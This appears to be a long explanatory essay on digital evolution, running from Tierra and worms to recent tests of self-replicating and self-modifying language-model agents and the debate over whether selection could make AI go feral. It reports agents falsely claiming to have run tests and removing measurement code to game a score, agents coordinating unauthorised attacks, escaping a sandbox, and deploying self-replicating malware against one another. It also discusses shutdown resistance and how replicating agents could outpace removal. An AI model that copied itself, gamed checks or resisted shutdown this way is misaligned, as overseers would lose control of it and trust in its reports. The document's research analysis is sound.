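They expected rapid evolution to depend on deliberate redesign rather than random mutation. People, and later perhaps the organisms themselves, would improve the organisms and pass each improvement straight to the next generation, as human cultures pass on ideas. This would largely avoid the problem of brittle code, because a designer who understands a program, or a language model that can write working code, breaks it much less often than random changes do.

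### A wildlife reserve for programs

By 1995 Ray was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and wanted to run Tierra across thousands of computers. *Digital Biodiversity Reserve* describes the plan as "a kind of wildlife reserve in cyberspace". In the original Tierra, short programs that copied themselves quickly had been hard to beat, and he hoped a more varied environment would reward greater complexity. He wanted to produce a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many kinds of animals more than 500 million years ago.

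*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes a plan for volunteers to run Tierra in the background on their own machines. The organisms would have more processor time when the owners were not working, so selection would favour those that could find idle machines and move to them. Ray imagined them migrating around the planet every day to stay where it was night.

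The organisms would still run only on simulated processors, with no direct access to the real network. When one moved, ordinary software that did not evolve would carry its code to Tierra on another machine. Ray compared this software to a mail program, which can safely carry messages from malicious people because the messages are only data. He planned strict limits on how much each organism could send, and the computer company Sun Microsystems hired an outside expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project's security. If people found a useful organism, they would "neuter" it so it could not reproduce and use it in an environment without mutation.

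The comparison with mail is less reassuring than it sounds, because data is harmless only as long as nothing runs it. Spafford points out that some applications treat part of a data file as instructions, which can let a virus spread. Macro viruses spread this way through documents. Only Tierra could run its organisms' code, so containment depended on Tierra having no flaw that let an organism affect the real machine. Running the organisms in Tierra was much less risky than running them directly on a PC, but evolution has often exploited flaws in simulators.

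Neutering the organisms was a more important precaution than removing mutation. Ray had once switched off mutation in the original Tierra to stop evolution, but the programs kept evolving. He found that they were mixing their code as they reproduced, so their offspring differed from both parents.

The networked version produced only modest results. Ray's *Evolution of Complexity* describes an ancestor that ran ten processes at once, which he called cells. Two of them copied the genome, and the other eight gathered information about other machines. During evolution, the information-gathering cells divided their work into two tasks, so the number of cell types rose from two to three. Ray considered this the first sign that the network could produce the kind of complexity he wanted, but he also wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments".

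In the 1995 proposal, Ray called carbon chemistry a "lousy medium" for processing information and expected evolution to do better in a medium designed for that purpose. Three years later, in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he conceded that the digital medium might be the poorer one. Organisms this limited did not test the containment severely.

### Decades of malware without a catastrophe

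Malware has caused large costs over several decades, but it has not caused deaths on a very large scale or a lasting loss of human control. People who write malware understand the systems they attack, so they can get past a defence far more efficiently than random mutation can, and random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it. If malware writers have not caused a catastrophe, selection acting on such code is unlikely to cause one.

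The record is less reassuring about software that could adapt by itself, because it contains hardly any. Iliopoulos and colleagues, one of whom worked for the antivirus vendor Symantec, write that antivirus systems dealt successfully with the new malware of 2007. Defenders could study each of those programs knowing that its function wouldn't change unless a person changed it. Self-adapting software could produce new variants wherever it spread, even after its author had lost interest or been imprisoned.

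The motives of human authors also affect how much harm malware does. A criminal who makes money from infected computers needs them to keep working, which limits some kinds of damage. Other authors want to destroy things. Selection for copying would probably eliminate a routine that only erased disks, because the routine takes up space and may destroy the machine that makes the copies. But it would not necessarily eliminate accidental damage, which Spafford thought made up most of the harm. A program that slowed down a hospital's computers could keep spreading as long as the slowdown did not reduce its copying.

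The harm a worm does also depends on what the infected machines are used for. In 1994, Spafford was already worried about society's growing reliance on computers for critical tasks. The Morris worm mostly disrupted research and teaching, but a worm no more sophisticated could do far more harm if it stopped computers that people needed for medical care or electricity.

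## Tests of language-model agents that copy or modify themselves

Computer worms have hardly evolved, mainly because random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code. Language models weaken this barrier because they have learned from a great deal of working code and can write changed versions of a program that still run. If half of a language model's edits work, about one program in 32 still works after five edits, compared with perhaps one in 31 trillion for random changes to machine code. An agent can do much better still by testing each edit before keeping it.

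An agent can also respond to what it finds on a machine, for example by reading an error message and trying something else, whereas a worm's author has to prepare for each kind of machine in advance. Neither ability is enough to make a population evolve, because evolution requires copying, heredity, variation and selection. Researchers have mostly tested these four separately.

### Copying

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers set during training. To copy itself to another computer, an agent has to get this file, find a machine that can run it, and set up the software that connects it to tools. *RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the job into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting the weights out, installing a copy and keeping it running. None of the models they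 tested could do the whole job. The institute reported that the best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. It also cautioned that a model might pass every task and still fail at the full sequence. For example, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of the full self-replication sequence. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates had risen sharply within a year, and that Claude Opus models exceeded 80% in some scenarios. One outside expert likened the result to a computer worm with an added ability to plan. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them tools and pointed them at deliberately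 weak targets, so the test measured whether the models could replicate, not whether they were inclined to.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether such a worm would need expensive hardware. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split a model with 26 billion weights across the boxes by hand. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes.

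The researchers then tested whether a model could install another model itself. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a model with 9 billion weights got a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In the most complete test, a larger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had to spread Llama 3.1 8B through an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

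People had made this possible by building the network, removing some of the security steps, supplying the surrounding software and starting the first copy. GLM-5.2 was also copying a different model, not itself. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers consider the result an upper bound, and quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

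Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to match GLM-5.2 in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the next stage of the forecast, in which small models that carry their own weights soon follow.

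Such a replicator would be hard to remove because no central machine controls it, though its numbers might take days to double. 量子位 describes a calculation based on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but together they would only match the output of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit into five ordinary servers. The model files are also several gigabytes, so an internet provider might notice a TV box sending them. Software like this could therefore be very persistent with little computing power, although its owner, or the software itself, could still use the devices to disrupt other systems. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a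 world where they are here to stay".

Exact copies of a weight file don't vary, but agents can pass on other information. When an agent in one of Anthropic's tests got stuck, the researchers' software started a new one and gave it the old one's error messages, notes and record of attempts. Over six generations, the success rate of a 9-billion-weight model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, although its weights never changed. Letting the small model consult a much stronger one didn't help, because it couldn't produce useful questions. The notes were inherited and varied, but 量子位 describes no competition between different sets of notes, so the improvement seems to have come from accumulated experience rather than selection.

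### Language models that reproduce with errors

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who researches digital evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden, treated the language model itself as the organism and looked for ways it could reproduce imperfectly and so evolve.

The first organism was a tiny model, with about 1.2 million weights, that had learned a single text, a 1,791-character Python program that served as its genome. When a surrounding system called the box prompted the model with "Let there be life!", the model wrote out the program. The box ran the program, which built a new model and trained it on the same text. The new model could then write out the program too. The organism used its genome both as instructions to follow and as something to copy, as von Neumann's machine did with its description.

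A model writes by drawing each character at random from the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally draws a wrong one, and these errors served as the mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring had exact copies of the genome, and every error in the others was fatal. Hintze then added comments, which Python ignores. All 20 offspring of a model with a misspelt word in a comment inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

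To test selection, Hintze built a version that made exact copies of itself only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome included 48 lines of simple arithmetic that set the size of the network and how it trained, so mutations could change these settings without breaking the program. Each organism in a population of 100 had a computing budget of 40 units. The ancestor used 15.6 units to train itself and one for each offspring, so it could produce 24. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations were responsible, each of which had disabled two of the 48 lines.

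An earlier version of this experiment chose parents by how few resources their training used. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The selection rule favored quick reproduction regardless of whether the copies worked.

Organisms could also adapt to a task. One lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze scored 20 offspring at each step and continued from the best one that could reproduce. The table was perfect after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip. However, the ancestor's program was designed to concentrate mutations in those 64 letters, and the lineage adapted no faster than a table mutated by an ordinary program. The tiny model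 had learned only its genome, so it could not use knowledge of programming to write better variations.

Anything not under selection decayed. A lineage that carried 100 facts could answer only 84 questions about them after 300 steps, and another lost almost half of a short story. In the block-catching lineage, the code that produced the mutations was also damaged. Hintze nevertheless thinks that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach". That task differs from the ones tested, and its difficulty would depend on whether partial progress towards the exploit brought any reward.

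Copying weights takes much less computation than training a new model, so Hintze also let organisms copy their weights with random changes. The weights themselves produced the program that did the copying, and most changes that had any effect broke it. The organisms improved from 50% to only about 60% on the block task at best, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve populations survived by evolving a version of the program in which the line that made the changes had become a comment and no longer ran. Organisms with this version copied themselves exactly, so none of their offspring carried a fatal mutation. They took over their populations, which then stopped evolving. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

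Selection can therefore eliminate the variation it depends on, which would make self-copying models less worrying, but the task in these runs never changed. In Avida, much higher mutation rates evolved when the rewards kept changing. Models might settle on exact copying less readily if they faced defenders who kept changing their methods.

For larger models, reproduction by training is expensive. Hintze used a real language model with 0.6 billion weights to generate text, then trained a new model on it. Training on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented chip and cost $100 to $200. After that, most of the new model's offspring had a working genome, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Training 100 models to a higher standard would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

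Models this small also cannot write the genome in the first place. Given a description of what was needed, five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized open models wrote a program that reproduced for at least two generations. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. The smallest successful model was 45 times as large as the one in the teaching experiment.

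### Agents that rewrite their own code

The mutations in Hintze's experiments were copying errors, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, a language model writes the changes on purpose. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible, so the newer system makes the change and tests the result.

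Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code that controls how the model uses its tools. Only the code evolves. A fixed program chooses a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines a record of tasks it failed and edits a copy of its own code. The program then tests the new agent on a set of programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Low scorers stay available as parents. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, much as some steps towards EQU had lowered fitness in Avida.

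After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a problem and comparing them.

Zhang and colleagues also report an agent gaming a metric. Some agents wrote that they had run tests when they hadn't, and the researchers gave the system the task of stopping this. They detected false reports using special markers in the record of genuine tool use. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one agent removed the code that recorded them, which disabled the measurement and gave the agent a perfect score without solving the problem. The GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers had done something similar, but it couldn't read instructions.

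The system has heredity, variation and selection, but the agents do not control their own reproduction. People chose the benchmarks, and the fixed program decides which agents have offspring. The 2026 dispute is partly about whether this makes such agents more like farm animals than wild ones.

### When a population could take off

Agents could become hard to stop without evolving at all, if identical copies multiplied faster than people shut them down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this possibility. They were partly responding to an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations. The model is this equation:

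τ dN/dt = N (κ p(N) − μ)

- N is the number of active agents, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ is the average time that one attempt to add agents takes.
- p(N) is the chance that N agents working together succeed in an attempt.
- κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success.
- μ is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt, for example because someone shuts them down.

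The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If every agent works alone, the chance of success is the same however many there are, so the population grows at every size or at none. If agents collaborate, a larger group may succeed more often. The population then has a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

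To estimate how success increases with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching choices. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the remaining cases but multiplies the work, and they assume that N agents can do N times as much useful work as one. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, this gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 raises its success rate only to about 12%, and the critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that 500 would shrink too.

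All these numbers are invented, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. Halving β would raise the critical size from 463 to about 13,400, and doubling it would lower it to 86. The model also assumes that the chance of losing an agent doesn't depend on how many there are. If larger groups were easier to detect and the required success rate rose from 20% to 25%, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. The model further assumes that one success lets every agent add more, which fits a discovery that opens many machines at once but not a case where each machine needs its own break-in. It also doesn't account for running out of machines, which would eventually stop the growth.

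The equation also describes an average, which can differ from the usual outcome when all the agents share one attempt. Suppose a successful attempt doubles the population, and 20% of the original agents are lost whether or not it succeeds. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds. A run with one success and four failures multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74. Most populations of that size would therefore shrink, while a few would grow enough to keep the average constant.

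Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework rather than a forecast, and they don't know whether any real population is near a threshold. There is some evidence that success on other tasks rises with the logarithm of the effort or the number of agents. But OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks cover at most 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and to re-estimate the threshold for each new language model.

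The four conditions are spread unevenly across these studies:

| System | Who or what makes the copies | Heredity | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | An agent, copying a different model | Exact | None | None |
| Zhou and Freeman, inherited notes | The researchers' software | Notes | New notes | None reported |
| Hintze, text as genome | The model and the box together | Text | Copying errors | Number of working offspring, or a task score |
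| Hintze, weights as genome | A program the model writes | Weights | Random changes | Task score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents edit copies; a fixed program manages them | Agent's code | Deliberate edits | Benchmark score |
| Crawley and Tanaka | Agents, by assumption | Fixed mix of agents | None over time | None |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had the most useful variation, but they reproduced only when an outside program let them. The test in which an agent spread software from device to device had no variation. A system that combined useful variation with spread between devices would be much closer to the self-adapting malware that Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined in 2011.

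### Imitation, training or selection

Even if researchers built such a system and its agents resisted shutdown or misled the people testing them, it would be hard to tell why. The agents might be imitating the human writing their language models learned from, which includes many people and fictional machines that try to stay alive. Reinforcement learning could also have strengthened the behaviour, because an agent that is switched off cannot finish its task and earn the reward. Or the behaviour might have spread because agents that had it left more copies.

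SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model each had to translate the same software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours, each had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Selection during the test can't explain this, because there were no generations of agents to select from. The agents could have been imitating stories of sabotage, following habits from training, or working out a way to finish a job that others kept undoing. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

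An experiment to determine why language-model agents resist shutdown would have to vary the possible causes separately. Researchers could train some models on ordinary text and others on text that never shows people or machines resisting death, capture or shutdown. Half of each group would then receive reinforcement learning on tasks that an agent can finish only if it keeps running, and the other half on tasks where being switched off does not reduce the reward. Agents from each of the four resulting groups would then reproduce with heritable changes for many generations in two separate populations. Agents that ran for longer would leave more copies in one population, while copying would be random in the other, as in the neutral shadow that Bedau and colleagues used.

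The researchers would measure how often agents disobeyed an instruction to stop, before and after the generations of copying. If models trained on the filtered text disobeyed much less from the start, imitation would explain much of the disobedience. A difference between the two kinds of reinforcement learning would suggest that training was a cause. If disobedience rose from 10% to 40% in the population under selection but only to 12% in its shadow, selection would account for about 28 percentage points of the increase.

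The filtering would be the hardest part. Almost every page of ordinary writing describes people wanting things, so a filter that removed every example would also remove most of the text. A model trained on the remaining text might also disobey less only because it was less capable, so the researchers would have to compare models that did equally well on unrelated tasks.

Imitation and selection can also work together. An agent might first resist shutdown because its model had learned to do so from a story, and selection might then make that agent's descendants common. Removing such stories from the training text would slow this process but might not prevent it, since an edit or an error could produce the same behaviour.

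There is already evidence from much simpler systems that selection can be enough to produce such behaviour. Hintze's twelve populations of exact copiers came from an ancestor that had learned only one program, written by another language model, and that program included an instruction to mutate. The populations still evolved to keep their genomes unchanged. The Z80 programs that copied themselves only after validation had started as random bytes. Neither result shows how much selection contributes to the behaviour of current language models, because their training could produce it in many other ways.

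## The dispute over whether selection alone makes software dangerous

Both sides accept that selection can produce self-protective behaviour in programs that want nothing. They disagree about whether AI systems that companies build, sell and replace undergo the same kind of selection, and about how much harm would follow if some of these systems began to reproduce without human control.

### Competition between developers

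Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems that act against people's interests. According to Boudry and Friederich, who wrote their paper largely in reply, Hendrycks starts from the claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because the systems differ from one another, some spread more than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into new systems.

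Hendrycks then argues that the AI agents that work best will spread, because companies and governments adopt them to keep up with rivals. An agent that must never break the law has fewer ways to do a job than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes do better. Competition also gives people a reason to check their agents less, since checking takes time. This can happen even if no developer wants it, because a company that builds a scrupulous agent can lose its customers to a less careful competitor.

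In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and his colleagues use "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, such as helping to design more intelligent successors that people understand less well. This avoids any claim about motives, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. A tractor that puts farm workers out of a job is selfish in much the same sense, yet it would not resist being switched off.

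Suppose, for illustration, that agents with loose constraints start as 1% of all agents, and that their numbers grow 5% more each quarter than those of strict ones. They would make up half of all agents after about 94 quarters, or 24 years. With a 20% advantage, it would take just over six years. But if customers, courts and regulators remove an extra 5% of the loose agents each quarter, the 5% advantage disappears, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. The outcome depends on whether people can tell the two kinds of agent apart and have a reason to remove the loose ones.

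### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. Selective breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but the expectation that selection produces selfishness comes only from evolution in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed.

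Boudry and Friederich follow biologists in treating control of reproduction as the test of domestication. Present AI systems pass easily because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, whereas house cats barely pass because most of them choose their own mates. However, a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

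Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and that legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They accept that this depends on strict regulation, liability for accidents and customers who want safety, and that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and its own engineers don't fully understand it. Another difference is that airline passengers are on board when something goes wrong. A company that buys a ruthless sales agent may keep the profits while other people bear the harm.

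Like Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would evolve animal-like drives and resist being switched off if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money over many generations. But Friederich is much more worried about AI than Boudry, who therefore calls their paper a "somewhat competitive collaboration".

### Self-preservation without evolution

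A system might also protect itself without any history of selection. If it chooses actions by predicting their results, it will usually predict that being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. This gives it a reason to keep running and, similarly, to acquire money and computing power. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that AI systems "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people deliberately build them otherwise.

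Most possible goals would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a system can bring about four final outcomes, one in which it is switched off immediately and three that require it to keep running. If its goal ranks the four in random order, being switched off comes first only a quarter of the time. With 100 possible outcomes, it comes first one time in 100. The system must be able to plan and must know that it can be switched off, but it doesn't need to fear death. A chess program doesn't know that it can be switched off, since it compares only positions on a board. Designers also don't choose goals at random, and they can try to build systems that prefer to stop when told to.

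In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He develops the objection in *What Does AI Want?* by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals persist across situations and are tied to staying alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets specific to a task. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

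Boudry's distinction is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot has ambitions. But an agent with a narrow goal can still have a reason to avoid interruption if its task is long and it can foresee what would stop it. A reader replied to Boudry with the case of OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called this self-preservation without malice. An agent pursuing a narrow task could have done the same things, so the case doesn't show that the models had lasting drives, only that an agent may not need such drives to cause trouble outside the environment it was put in.

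Instrumental convergence requires foresight, while selection requires copying and heritable differences, and neither depends on the other's requirements. An objection to one argument therefore does not refute the other. Neither argument requires a system to have human motives or to learn from human writing.

### The case for worrying before human-level AI

In April 2026 the Hungarian biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment does the selecting. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism,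 deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems such as Tierra.

Experiments with digital organisms support the claim that parasitism and stealing can evolve without intelligence, but not that they reliably do. Tierra produced parasites in a world where programs could run each other's code, and stealing stayed rare in most of the Z80 experiments that Jha and colleagues ran.

Müller and colleagues conclude that AI could become dangerous long before it matched human abilities. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. The rabies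 example shows that a manipulator need not be cleverer than its victim, but the virus has been under selection in mammals for far longer than any software has evolved among people.

Müller and colleagues expect software to need less time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that AI systems could pass on what they learn, combine parts of different models and search public code for functions that would help them spread. The researchers compare this to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

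Boudry and Friederich had drawn the opposite conclusion, because such borrowing makes evolution less Darwinian. This is a reasonable argument against expecting AI systems to develop an animal's whole set of drives by gradually accumulating small changes. It gives less reason to doubt that they could survive attempts to remove them, since bacteria that borrow resistance genes are also further from Godfrey-Smith's paradigm but are harder to kill.

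Müller and colleagues' boldest claim is that AI may begin a "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the origin of DNA or of many-celled life. They note that AI systems still depend on people to maintain them and that their evolution is not yet open-ended. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that the growth in scale and complexity that Müller and colleagues describe also happens in ordinary evolution, so it isn't yet evidence of a major transition.

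The April article also acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself. By July, its authors were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, some without explicit prompting and some by exploiting security flaws. They admitted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that the abilities could lead to an ecosystem scenario. In Palisade's experiments, however, the models were following instructions to replicate.

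### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and pass it on. In their view, this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", since a company may select its models for docility, but a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and criminals for skill at attack.

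In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by thousands of independent people is still breeding. Medieval farmers created new crop varieties without a central plan. He thinks breeders are less likely to converge on one selfish type of AI because they want different things, just as dog breeders have produced both poodles and rottweilers. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

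Variety among breeders prevents convergence only if they have no preferences in common. Hobbyists might want many different things from their models and still all prefer models that don't refuse requests. That trait would then spread through all their lines, even though it was nobody's main aim.

Breeders also don't always know what they are selecting. A platform that promotes whichever chatbot keeps people talking has chosen a measure, but nobody has decided how the chatbot should hold their attention. It might do so by being useful, or by making lonely people feel guilty when they leave. Boudry's comparison with cigarettes fits a company that designs its product to be addictive better than one that discovers the addiction afterwards. Similarly, the researchers using GenProg controlled which programs survived and still got one they didn't want, which returned an empty list.

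Boudry is right that it matters whether humans do the selecting, because they can change their minds. The platform can adopt another measure, and hobbyists can delete their models. In an ecosystem, there may be nobody who can decide to stop the process. Open weights are an intermediate case, because the original developer can't recall the copies, but each copy still runs only because somebody chooses to run it.

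Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. He considers it a form of breeding because people chose its benchmarks.

### Whether breeding for ability weakens control

Farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, which allows people to control other species. They expect more capable systems to become better at deceiving people and avoiding control.

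Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which programmers have improved for decades. The programs now play far better than any person, but they are no harder to switch off than before. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence. Someone has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

The Price equation implies that when developers select for one trait, another spreads only if the two are correlated. Chess programs differ in how well they play, but none can mislead its operator or break into a computer, so selecting for better play could not increase those abilities. Chess therefore does not show that selection is safe for language-model agents. Developers select these agents for programming and for working without help, skills that overlap heavily with those an agent would need to copy itself to another machine.

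Chess is a counterexample to the idea that intelligence of any kind makes software disobedient, but it doesn't refute the claim that some abilities would make a disobedient system harder to stop. Boudry mainly discusses whether AI systems would have an incentive to escape, while Müller and colleagues mainly discuss whether they would be able to. An agent could become much more able to escape without becoming more inclined to, and a criminal's instruction might then be enough to make it try.

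The comparison with farm animals has weaknesses on both sides. Breeders selected for tameness, which made domestic animals easier to control, as Szathmáry's institute acknowledges. AI companies also train their systems to be obedient, so ability is not the only trait under selection. But The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. The history of domestication therefore cannot show whether tameness would last in such an animal.

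### Deception without a stake

Müller and colleagues argue that language models already deceive people and that this makes it harder to select the safe ones. Boudry doubts that this is deception, a word biologists use for false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce. Moths with better false eyes on their wings leave more offspring, for example, though they intend nothing. In his July rejoinder, Boudry argues that a language model gains no such benefit, because whether it fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. In his view, it has learned from human writing how deceivers talk, and it produces deceptive text when the situation suggests it, just as it will declare its love in a romantic story.

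By this definition, the Avida organisms that stopped replicating during Ofria's test were closer to deceivers than a language model that lies about its work. The definition helps explain where a behaviour came from, but it doesn't measure the danger. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. A system with that leverage might then gain the means to replicate. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, but denies that any selfish goal lies behind it.

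Boudry's two essays are also in tension. In the first, he says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers a model's fitness. He cites newer models' improving scores on tests of whether they do what people want. In the second, he says that a model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives. But if companies retrain the models they catch deceiving, the habits that survive will include any they don't catch. Successful deception would then affect what gets copied, although much more weakly and slowly than it does for the moth. Better test scores could mean that models have become more honest, or that the tests don't detect the dishonesty that remains.

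Boudry and Friederich considered an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness in order to survive. They replied that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the scenario can't explain how selfishness evolves. To count as Darwinian, the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They also admitted that people facing a catastrophe would take little comfort in the fact that natural selection didn't cause it.

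### What outward tests can miss

A breeder who doesn't understand how an organism works can judge it only by what it does. Müller and colleagues say that people will increasingly have to evaluate AI systems in this way, which they call "phenotypic", and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. If people then used the system a billion times, they could expect about a thousand such failures. Testers can improve these odds by looking for situations likely to cause failures, but only if they can guess what those situations are.

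Boudry concedes that testing without understanding is risky, but replies that for thousands of years breeders who knew nothing about genes still produced useful dogs and crops. He and Friederich mention that some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. However, a poisonous potato spreads only if farmers keep planting it, so they can learn from the first people who fall ill. If a software system, in a rare failure, copies itself onto machines its owner doesn't control, withdrawing the original won't remove the copies.

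Who controls reproduction also affects which traits a test favours. Ofria's organisms gained from hiding their speed because they copied themselves outside the test. If Ofria had made every copy himself and chosen the parents by their test results, being faster elsewhere would have brought them no extra offspring, so they would have gained nothing by hiding their speed. Unwanted traits could still have spread by raising the score or by chance, but the loss of this advantage gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on who does the copying.

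### Whether an arms race would end in stalemate

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that if some AI systems did go feral, they would be very hard to eradicate, because imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones that evaded removal. He notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Boudry nevertheless expects an arms race without a permanent winner. Malware and the defenses against it have adapted to each other for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. Early humans did wipe out several large animals, but he regards that as a contest between a clever species and much less clever ones, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI that people had set to hunt it. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that nobody had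 time to respond, which he considers very implausible.

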